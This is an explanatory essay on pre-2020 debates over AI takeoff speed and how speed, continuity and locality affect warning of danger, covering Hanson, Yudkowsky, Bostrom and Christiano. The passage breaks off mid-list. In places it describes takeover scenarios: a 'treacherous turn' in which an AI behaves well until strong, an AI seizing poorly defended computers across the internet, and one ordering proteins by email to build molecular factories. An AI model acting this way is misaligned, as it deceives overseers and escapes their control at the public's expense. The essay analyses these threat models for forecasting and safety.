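# Takeoff speed and advance warning: how views on the pace of AI progress shaped expectations of danger signals before 2020

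## Takeoff, continuity and warning: the terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Writers on AI risk use *takeoff* to mean the possible transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. From 2008 to 2020, a small group of them, mostly posting on a few linked blogs, disagreed about how that transition would go. Some pictured one laboratory's system surpassing the rest of the world within days, while others pictured years of upheaval across the whole economy.

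The practical question was whether people would see dangerous AI coming early enough to act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, wrote in a profile of the researcher Katja Grace that many people worry humanity "cannot afford to be surprised" by AGI. "Fast", "slow" and "warning" each had more than one meaning in these debates, and people often used the same word for different ideas. We therefore can't assume that a fast takeoff means no warning and a slow one means plenty, though that might turn out to be right.

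### Who argued, and when

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began the argument in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated whether a generally intelligent AI would improve itself very quickly, an outcome they nicknamed "foom". They debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works, later collected the posts and a transcript of the live debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider readership with his book *Superintelligence*.

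MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that no signal would make it socially acceptable for everyone to react at once. Two sceptical treatments of sudden takeoff followed in February 2018. On 23 February AI Impacts, Grace's research group, posted *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which lists reasons to expect a jump and replies to each. On 24 February Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) remarked that Christiano had had "basically the same idea at the same time" and complained that ten years of debate had changed very few minds.

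Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten later described a "gradualist torch" passing from Hanson to Christiano, though he added in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Replies to Christiano continued through 2019. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a soft takeoff could leave one actor in charge, and Matthew Barnett defended continuous takeoff against what he saw as misreadings. In April 2020 AI Impacts published the results of its search for sudden jumps in past technology. On the podcast AXRP, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace said the aim was to learn when technologies have seen big jumps, how often, and in what kinds of situation.

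### Speed

Bostrom measured takeoff with a clock. The clock starts when a machine reaches roughly human level and stops when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. He sorted the possible readings into classes:

| Bostrom's class | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations already in place |
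| Moderate | Months or years | Respond somewhat, with little time for testing or negotiation |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Build institutions, test each stronger system in turn |

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote of a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." According to *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the book's chapter on takeoff speed, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

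The length of a takeoff is hard to measure in calendar time because its start and end are unclear. An AI may outdo people at some tasks and trail them at others for years, so it is hard to say when it reaches human level. The end is unclear because Bostrom compared the AI with humanity, which would presumably be getting more capable too, with AI systems of its own. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a February 2020 survey of the vocabulary, collects several proposed fixes. Tobias Baumann proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity rises, and counting time in units that adjust for the pace of economic or social change. Other critics wanted to count the work needed to make AI systems safe, which is closer to what matters but much harder to measure. Calendar time remained in use despite these objections, probably because it is easy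 to measure.

### Continuity

Progress is continuous when it stays close to what its past trend would predict. AI Impacts defines a technological discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above that prediction, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, the ratings of the best chess programs had climbed fairly steadily until 2007, when they jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress at once.

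Someone has to choose the trend line, though, and AI Impacts admits to using judgment. Barnett showed how much the choice can matter. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecaster who extended the earlier century's trend would have missed the industrial revolution, while one who expected growth to speed up might have seen no break from the trend.

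A takeoff can be fast but continuous, or slow but discontinuous. To illustrate the first case, suppose an index of AI ability doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. On day *t*, the index stands at 730 / (730 − *t*). Suppose it reaches human level at the end of the eighth doubling, on about day 727. The next doubling takes a day and a half, and every later doubling happens before day 730. Physical limits would stop the process somewhere, but if superintelligence lies below those limits, this takeoff is fast by Bostrom's classification even though the index never departs from its trend. Anyone who had spotted the pattern in the first year and a half could have predicted the rest of the curve.

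For the opposite case, suppose that AI reaches human level and then gains one point a year on a scale where superintelligence is sixty points higher. In the tenth year somebody finds a new algorithm worth fifteen points, after which progress returns to one point a year. The takeoff is slow, lasting about forty-five years, but it includes a sudden jump equal to fifteen years of progress that nobody could have predicted from the trend.

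Bostrom's own model of growth helps explain why a smooth curve can be so steep. He wrote it as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Past a point Bostrom called the crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the effort, so optimization power rises with the AI's ability. If optimization power rises in proportion to ability and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls, growth is faster than exponential, as in the invented index. The equation does not require a break in the curve. AI Impacts conceded the same about AI that improves AI: each step would be only a little faster than the last, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, but if growth sped up enough, it would look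 much like one to the people living through it.

In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, Alexander compared continuous but fast AI progress to Mount Everest. Each point on the face is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but the face is still steep. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

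### Locality

Locality concerns whether one project pulls far ahead in powerful AI or the gains spread across many. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly over this. Hanson thought that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, but he rejected the idea that one project, or a handful, would outstrip everybody else. Their main disagreement is easy to miss because people tend to remember Hanson as expecting a slow takeoff, which Barnett calls inaccurate. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reached a related view by another route. He expected many specialised AI services, each better at its own job than any single all-purpose system.

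How much a lead matters depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a rival is exactly one month behind the leader. On the invented index, the rival has about one eleventh of the leader's score on the day the leader reaches human level, and a few days later the comparison means almost nothing. On the scale that climbs one point a year, the rival is a twelfth of a point behind. But if the leading laboratory publishes its methods as it goes, there may be little or no lead on either curve.

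Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. AI Impacts thought this arguably requires a large discontinuity. Grace was a little more cautious in her own post, writing that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this seemed less likely. Kokotajlo's 2019 reply targeted this link between continuity and locality.

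### Why "slow" meant two things

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that weaker AI would transform the world before the most powerful AI arrived. His test was whether the world economy doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. He thought the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI would probably be years, rather than months or decades. Bostrom would have called a takeoff lasting a few years moderate, so a reader who came to Christiano from *Superintelligence* could easily think "slow" meant decades.

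Bostrom and Christiano also measured takeoff over different periods. Bostrom started from human-level AI, and much of Christiano's takeoff happens before that point. One future could therefore fit both descriptions. AI might remake the economy over four years, meeting Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, and then go from human level to superintelligence in a few days, which Bostrom would class as fast.

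If AI contributes to AI research throughout, smooth progress may well bring powerful AI sooner than a late breakthrough would. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word "slow" is therefore misleading and has caused much wasted argument. Each author also introduced new terms, which added to the confusion. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several, including Yudkowsky's "returns on cognitive reinvestment", Bostrom's "recursive self-improvement" (an AI designing a better version of itself, which then does the same) and Christiano's "slow" and "fast". Current teaching material has mostly resolved this. The textbook chapter *Takeoff*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats speed and continuity as separate factors. "Gradual takeoff" is the safer name for what Christiano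 had in mind, with "slow" reserved for calendar time.

### Four parts of a warning

"Warning" also needs defining, since it can refer to two kinds of evidence. A *capability signal* is evidence that very powerful AI is near, such as a system that can suddenly do most of a research engineer's job. A *danger signal* is evidence that AI systems are harmful or out of control. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on Yudkowsky's essay, gives an example of each. An AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could be a capability signal if enough people agreed beforehand to treat it as one, while an AI that tries to break out of a laboratory is a danger signal.

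The capability signal and the danger signal can each appear without the other. A crude trading program that wrecks a market shows that AI can do harm but gives little evidence of how close AGI is. Bostrom described the reverse case, a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its makers once it is strong. People watching such a system would see its abilities grow but might see no misbehaviour until too late. Continuity affects the capability signal fairly directly, because people can extrapolate a trend that holds. Its effect on the danger signal is less obvious, because that signal also depends on how weaker systems behave.

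*Shared acceptance* means that enough people, including those with the power to act, agree on what a signal means and know that the others agree. For decades people proposed tests that would show AGI to be close, first beating the best humans at chess, then at Go, then holding a convincing conversation. AI systems have since passed these tests, but people never widely concluded that AGI was about to arrive. Locality also affects shared acceptance, because if one secretive project is far ahead, only a few dozen employees have the best evidence and everyone else has to take their word for it.

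The last part is the *time left* to act, which depends on speed and on how long acceptance and response take. If people accept a signal on date *A*, an adequate response takes time *R*, and the danger arrives on date *D*, then the warning is usable only when *A* + *R* is no later than *D*. If a signal appears four years before the danger, but governments spend three years arguing about whether it is real and the response, perhaps a treaty with inspections, takes two more, they finish a year late. If a signal appears only eighteen months ahead, but everybody accepts it within a month and the response takes a year, they finish five months early.

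## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

On 18 November 2008, a few days into the debate, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They differed modestly on how it would arrive. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write the first such AI directly, while Hanson expected it to come from emulations, computer simulations of real human brains. Hanson wrote in the debate eBook that their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

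For that event to happen, one project has to pull ahead of everybody else, quickly and without outsiders noticing. Nearly all of Hanson's objections were to the first of these conditions, so his figure of under 1% doesn't mean that he expected the world to get good notice of powerful AI. He thought that earlier leaps in economic growth had arrived "with little warning".

### A rise in "weeks or hours"

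Yudkowsky claimed that AI would probably go through a fast, local increase in capability at some point, on a timescale of "weeks or hours". The size of the increase mattered more to him than its exact pace. He wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a December 2008 list of his positions, that his argument would still hold if the increase took two years.

Yudkowsky based the claim on a general account of optimization, which he defined as the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly jumbling a car's atoms would almost never produce a vehicle, so any process that reliably produces cars must have a lot of this ability. Natural selection and human minds both have it. But cats never redesigned the natural selection that produced them, and people built up science using much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, the improver stayed nearly fixed while its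 products got better. Yudkowsky allowed for a few exceptions, such as sex in biology and writing in human history, which made small changes to the improver. He thought these changes were important enough to mark off the great eras of life and civilisation.

Yudkowsky thought that progress in an AI that could redesign itself would either fizzle out or explode, because the system making the improvements would itself keep changing. For it to grow at a pace people find comfortable, each gain would have to make the next one harder by almost exactly the right amount, and he saw no reason to expect that. A reader objected in the comments that Yudkowsky refused to do any precise mathematics, and asked how he could rule out a rise that took six months or several years if he couldn't predict the curve. Yudkowsky answered that we can judge a target to be small without knowing exactly where the shot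 will land. That is a fair reply if only a narrow range of conditions would produce gradual growth, which was the point in dispute.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November 2008, Yudkowsky described three ways steady effort can produce a sudden jump. He added a fourth, recursion, the next day.

A cascade happens when one development makes another possible. Farming made people settle, settled people traded regularly, trade produced records of debts, and the records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their lives on one subject. None of this required people to search harder for new ideas. Yudkowsky suggested that human intelligence arose in the same way, writing that our ancestors "fell up the stairs". He also admitted that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult.

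Yudkowsky used "cycle" to mean a repeatable process that feeds its output back in as input. His example was somebody who turns a potato and an hour's work into a potato clock, sells the clock for two potatoes, and starts again. Economists study such cycles because they repeat regularly. Scientific discoveries are harder to study this way, since nobody makes the same discovery twice.

An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. They evolve so many of these special cases that general addition never becomes worth evolving. A person who understands addition doesn't need the special cases. If intelligence has general principles, as addition does, a team that discovers them could suddenly overtake its rivals, and so could an AI that learns to do AI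 research.

Recursion means that the improver improves itself, and Yudkowsky's own examples show how easily the gains can level off. Suppose an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, works on its own code and becomes 20% faster. With the time it saves, it finds further savings that bring the total gain to 24%, then to 24.8%. Each round yields a fifth as much as the one before, so the total gain never passes 25%.

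EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer. It used rules of thumb to solve problems such as designing fleets for the war game Traveller, and it also had rules for improving its rules, including the improvement rules themselves. It became champion at Traveller without having played a human before. Then it stopped improving, even though Lenat pruned its rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight. A sceptic could reasonably say that the only example of recursion in an actual AI had failed, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it had succeeded.

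### The uranium pile

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of a cycle came from physics. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team was stacking layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers.

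With layer 57 in place, the team slowly drew out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did. With *k* at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes, rising more than 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes.

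Yudkowsky argued that a small, ordinary change can make a system behave completely differently. An extra layer of bricks on a nuclear pile might raise *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, from 0.9994 to 1.0006. Anyone who reasoned that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been dangerously wrong.

Even so, people who knew what to measure had plenty of warning. If a steady trickle of stray neutrons feeds a pile whose *k* is below 1, the neutron count settles at a level proportional to 1 / (1 − *k*). The pile multiplies the trickle tenfold at a *k* of 0.9, a hundredfold at 0.99, and about 1,700-fold at 0.9994. A physicist who knew this formula could work out how close the pile was to the threshold from the neutron count, but not from the number of layers alone.

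How much time people have after the threshold is a separate matter. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI, explained that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile were released late, when the products of earlier fissions decayed. The reaction grew slowly because it needed those late neutrons to keep growing. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

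In AI, the equivalent of *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. If AI has a similar threshold, people would need to know how close it is and how fast growth would be beyond it. Yudkowsky thought people could not yet work out either precisely, because nobody understood thinking programs as well as Fermi understood uranium. He hoped at most to find out whether such a threshold exists.

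Yudkowsky warned against treating the nuclear pile as evidence about AI. Self-improvements aren't identical the way neutrons are, and an AI might work around an obstacle, whereas a pile can't push out its control rods. Grace (2015) noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nuclear bombs were thousands of times more powerful than earlier explosives, but that this jump came from tapping a different source of energy and has no obvious parallel in AI. Yudkowsky's comparison instead concerned a single pile going from inert to highly reactive.

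One reader thought the story favoured Hanson, because Fermi had trusted a well-tested theory and Hanson was also relying on an established body of theory, while Yudkowsky told him not to be so confident in it. Another reader replied that Fermi's theory described a precise mechanism that he could check by experiment, whereas Hanson was extrapolating roughly from a handful of historical events. That seems right to me, but Yudkowsky had no numbers to check either.

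### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson started from the history of growth, which he described as mostly steady, with rare shifts to a much faster rate. He counted perhaps four shifts: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago, and industry about two hundred years ago. Within an era, growth tends to slow as people use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can also explore more ideas, which tends to speed growth up.

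In IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, Hanson estimated the effect of another shift in economic growth like the last two. Growth would become 60 to 250 times faster, and the world economy, which was doubling about every 15 years, would double in a week to a month (quoted in Econlib, 2008). His multipliers imply slightly slower growth, with a doubling time of about three weeks to three months. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

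Hanson was tentative about this forecast. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* opens with him expecting a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that this was a bit too bold and that his last draft had said only that such a break "may" come. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, he put the chance of failure between a quarter and a half.

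Yudkowsky thought the method was wrong in principle. He pointed out that house prices had risen for years and then fallen, though the nature of housing had not changed. He thought a trend was even less reliable when its causes changed. Computer chips had improved steadily for decades, but the engineers improving them had all been humans who thought at about the same speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, progress ought to speed up, regardless of the past trend. He also objected to giving one figure for the effect of the next great invention, whatever it turned out to be. He could believe that drugs that each added five IQ points might cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but he saw no reason to expect the same figure from an AI that rewrites itself.

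Hanson replied that his concepts came from economists who had tested them against many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky's were new and untested. He also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the improver matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. As far as he could tell, all three had sped up growth by similar amounts. He doubted that writing explained the gains from farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

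I think Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about whether past growth rates can be extrapolated after the causes of growth change, but it falls well short of establishing a takeoff in "weeks or hours". If the old rates don't apply to self-improving AI, progress could be faster or slower than Hanson guessed. To show that it would be faster, and happen in one place, Yudkowsky needed his claims about recursion to be true.

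### UberTool

Hanson thought that a small team with a head start was the least plausible part of the story. In the first post of the debate, he asked readers to imagine being a venture capitalist with a proposal from a company called UberTool. The company had found a set of tools that help improve one another. It planned to keep the improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince readers that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

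The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and went on to lead a team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart had seen the importance of the century's most powerful invention long before most people, and his team was using its own tools to make better ones. Yet the team never became radically better at improving its tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

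Hanson doubted that a glimpse of the future would have saved him. He wrote that useful tools need a few big ideas and also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If that is also true of AI, the insights will accumulate across many firms, and a secretive project will miss most of them.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's tools weren't recursive enough, meaning they did too little to help build better tools. He guessed that a computer made someone perhaps 10% better at certain problems, and much of the work of improving computers still got no help from computers. If every mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, the outcome might have been different. Others in the comments thought 10% was far too low for someone with modern tools. Their objection slightly supports Hanson, because the more computers help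 their users, the stranger it is that no small team has ever used them to pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap grows when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices ("lumpiness", which became important in later arguments). It shrinks when competitors buy from one another, follow common standards, or can find out what the others are doing. He thought information leaks were the main reason farming and industry had spread much more evenly than the first form of life, which seems to have wiped out every rival. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. He said that this and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't.

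Even with the gains spread across many firms, though, a world economy that doubles every month would overwhelm most institutions.

### Who would have seen it coming?

Yudkowsky did not expect past trends to help much. He called the first self-copying molecule the first great break in history and wrote, "No extrapolation of previous trends could have spotted it." He added that he wouldn't have guessed it either. He also doubted that even a perfect reasoner could predict how long an AI would take to solve a given problem, since that might depend on features of the problem that nobody had yet explored.

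He gave a more specific reason why an unimpressive AI might not stay that way. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough to rent them, and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, fifty years of work now takes five, and each improvement makes the next one quicker. Anyone watching its progress a week before it gained the extra computers would have had good reason not to worry.

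Hanson wrote that new modes of growth begin "with little warning", and he thought the next transition would take "a few years at most". The change would at least be public, because it would affect prices, wages and output across the whole economy. Official figures might still be of little use. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow eightfold in a quarter, so a quarterly report would be badly out of date by the time it appeared.

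The most direct exchange about warning came in the comments on Yudkowsky's December list. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible halfway through a two-year rise, "that might give the world a year to destroy it". Yudkowsky answered that they were still discussing a local rise, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". The length of the takeoff settled little between them because they disagreed about whether one project could keep a secret. Some later readers cited hedge funds, which keep their source code private, and another asked what the project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's goals.

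Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's own timing might leave more room for warning than he supposed. Yudkowsky expected the main intelligence explosion when an AI understood its own field well enough to rewrite a leading AI textbook. The reader thought years or decades of obviously impressive machines would come before one that capable. But Yudkowsky had already allowed that the rise might begin with a much more primitive AI and reach the textbook stage on the way. In that case, the impressive machines would exist only briefly, and perhaps only inside the laboratory.

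### Three values of *k*

The live debate in June 2011 covered the same themes, and Yudkowsky's 2013 report advanced the argument further. In it he named the quantity he thought the two sides were arguing about, "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He then described three possibilities by analogy with a nuclear pile.

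| Return on reinvestment | Yudkowsky's name | Why it might be so | What the world sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each gain in ability costs exponentially more effort | Human-level AI that isn't worth its cost, and life much as before |
| *k* slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | Progress depends on the whole economy, and one AI adds only a little | Growth speeds up gradually across the world |
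| *k* far above 1, with quick feedback | Intelligence explosion | The AI can reinvest in its own software and hardware without waiting for new factories | One system races ahead |

Yudkowsky attributed the middle view to Hanson, noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. He wrote that this scenario would bring unprecedented economic upheaval but leave humans "some chance to react". He described the explosion in more detail. In that scenario, the AI works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within 72 hours. It then uses the proteins to build its own molecular factories. Each step relies on an existing service, so the AI needs no new industry until it can build one.

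To help settle the matter, the report also proposed that each side write down its curve for returns on reinvestment and say which facts about the past would prove it wrong. Yudkowsky offered evidence from evolution, where improvements in the brain did not seem to need exponentially more time as brains got better. The argument is informal, and he admitted his short version was heavily simplified. He also thought some things people wanted to know, including the date of an intelligence explosion, probably could not be known.

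### What Bostrom's formula does to the time left

Bostrom's formula, optimization power divided by recalcitrance, can quantify the difference. If the AI supplies all the effort, optimization power equals its level of intelligence, *I*, which starts at 1. The result then depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves.

| Recalcitrance as *I* grows | Rate of improvement | Time from 1 to 10 | Time from 10 to 1,000 |
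|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square root of *I* | √*I* | 4.3 | 56.9 |
| Stays constant | *I* | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | *I*² | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When the rate is *I*, the time between two levels is the natural logarithm of their ratio. A tenfold rise takes ln 10, or 2.3 units, and a hundredfold rise takes twice as long. When the rate is *I*², the time between levels *a* and *b* is 1/*a* − 1/*b*. The rise from 1 to 10 takes 0.9 units, and the hundredfold rise from 10 to 1,000 takes 0.099.

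Suppose that the unit is a year, that the AI becomes dangerous when *I* reaches 1,000, and that everyone accepts the evidence when *I* reaches 10. With constant recalcitrance, they have about four years and seven months left, enough for a treaty that takes three years. With falling recalcitrance, they have 36 days. An earlier alarm doesn't help much in the falling case. If people react when *I* reaches 2, they have six months, compared with more than six years under constant recalcitrance. Even someone who reacts on the first day of the falling case has less than a year.

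It would also be hard to tell at the start which case applied. *I* reaches 2 after about eight months in the constant case and six months in the falling one, and people would have to notice that difference in a measure nobody knows how to construct. The clearest sign is the doubling time, which stays the same in the constant case and halves with each doubling in the falling one. But by the time several doublings have made this obvious, most of the year has passed.

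In 2014 Hanson replied to Bostrom's book on Overcoming Bias, asking how a small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world. He saw intelligence as a large collection of useful skills, or modules, with no single place to improve it. Better software might help to write better software, but the project would gain no advantage if the rest of the world had it too. If the project kept its work secret, it would lose income that might have paid for its growth. In terms of the formula, Hanson was saying that *I* mostly belongs to the world. A steep curve for everybody is a different danger from a steep curve for one laboratory, but the numbers in the table are just as alarming if the whole world is on the bottom row.

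Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later and blunter version of Hanson's argument from his book on brain emulations. Hanson compared the local intelligence explosion to a "super-villain comic book plot" and gave fifteen reasons to doubt it. He argued, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, that better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. One reader complained that the sources for these statements were weaker than the statements themselves, and Muehlhauser agreed.

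### The missing middle

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo returned to the 2008 argument in a written discussion with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky had focused on one very powerful idea, recursive self-improvement, and neglected how messy such ideas become in practice. As a result, Ngo said, Yudkowsky had predicted a leap from very little self-improvement to a great deal, "without much of an intermediate period during which we can learn and prepare".

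Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had produced powerful abilities without self-improvement. But he said he had never claimed that AI would reach human-level generality through self-improvement. His old posts only partly support him. In December 2008 he wrote that the story of a primitive AI exploding into a sophisticated one did not fully represent his views, but he also called it a major possibility. He had left other routes open, though a reader in 2008 would probably have expected self-improvement to come earlier in AI's development than it did.

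Ngo also asked what the theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that there had been only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, so people had to reason from what was already known about those. He thought anyone who refused would end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. The shortage of examples also makes Yudkowsky's own confidence harder to justify, because two are not much support for a forecast about a third.

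Deep learning also went against some of Hanson's expectations. He had expected brain emulations to come first, and in 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Machine learning has progressed much faster than brain emulation, and Astral Codex Ten concluded that this probably makes his position less relevant than it was in 2008. Neural networks also learned broad abilities from data, whereas Hanson had imagined programmers slowly building a library of modules. The success of deep learning doesn't refute his objection to the idea that one project could outrun the world, because that objection doesn't depend on these expectations.

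The question about *k* still applies to any laboratory that uses AI to do AI research, but it is easy to answer too quickly. Suppose that AI does half of the steps in a research project instantly and people do the other half at their old pace. The project goes twice as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the steps, it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% it goes a hundred times as fast. Most of the speedup comes at the end, when the last human steps disappear. A laboratory could therefore hand over most of its research to AI over several years and see fairly modest gains until late in the process.

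That gradual handover is the kind of intermediate period that Ngo said was missing. Its length depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining steps, and the laboratory could measure that pace well before outsiders noticed any change in its products. But faster research is not enough to show that *k* is above 1, because each discovery may also be harder to make than the last. In that case the process slows down, like the compiler that could never get past 25%.

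## Christiano's 2018 case for gradual takeoff

In his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that the main disagreement was over the years before superintelligence, not over what a superintelligence could do. As he understood them, fast-takeoff writers imagined somebody about to gain a decisive strategic advantage in a world much like that of 2018, whereas he imagined that weaker AI would already have radically changed the world by then. His post was largely about the middle period that Ngo, in 2021, complained was missing from Yudkowsky's theory.

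### The doubling test

Christiano stated the disagreement in terms of world output, the total value of the goods and services that all countries produce in a year. He called takeoff gradual if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

| Time for output to double | Annual growth needed |
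|---|---|
| 23 years | 3%, close to the recent rate |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

As Christiano described the fast view, economic growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% (a doubling every ten or eleven weeks) without a period of growth at around 30%. He thought very powerful AI might bring growth of around 50% a year, and that incredibly powerful AI would probably follow some years later.

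A smooth curve can pass or fail this test. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, output might double in eight years, then four, then two, then one. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as gradual. If each doubling instead takes a tenth as long as the last, output might double in twenty years, then two years, then ten weeks. That curve is also smooth, but no four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins. When doubling times shrink by a constant factor, the dividing line is a factor of four. Christiano's test therefore measures how sharply growth accelerates, and somebody could accept everything he wrote about continuity and still expect the economy to fail it.

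### Two exceptions, both ancient

The test is attractive partly because people can apply it to the past. At AI Impacts, Kokotajlo used historical estimates of world output to calculate, for each date, how long output had taken to double. If it had taken *n* years, he checked whether output had ever doubled in 4*n* years or less before that doubling began.

He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. The records before that are sparse, but at the rate just before 10,000 BC a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, far longer than the 24,000 that the pattern allows. The three centuries after 1300 were nearly a third exception, but some of that growth was probably recovery, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300. The industrial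 revolution fits the pattern.

These data are weak. Most come from a 1998 set of estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and one reader pointed out that the early figures seem to be guesses about population combined with a nearly constant output per person. A May 2020 note on Kokotajlo's page also warns that the spreadsheet behind the check was temporarily wrong. Even so, when a reader showed Christiano the exceptions, he agreed that he had been wrong to say his threshold would break any plausible historical precedent. He said that a fast takeoff would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times, and he suspected that later revisions to the data would soften the early accelerations.

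The pattern held for industry and probably failed for farming, and there is no obvious way to tell which one AI will resemble. Hanson's forecast might fail the test too, since the short transition he expected leaves little room for a complete four-year doubling. Yet Christiano considered Hanson a central example of a believer in slow takeoff.

### Why weaker AI should come first

Christiano's basic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

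1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first.
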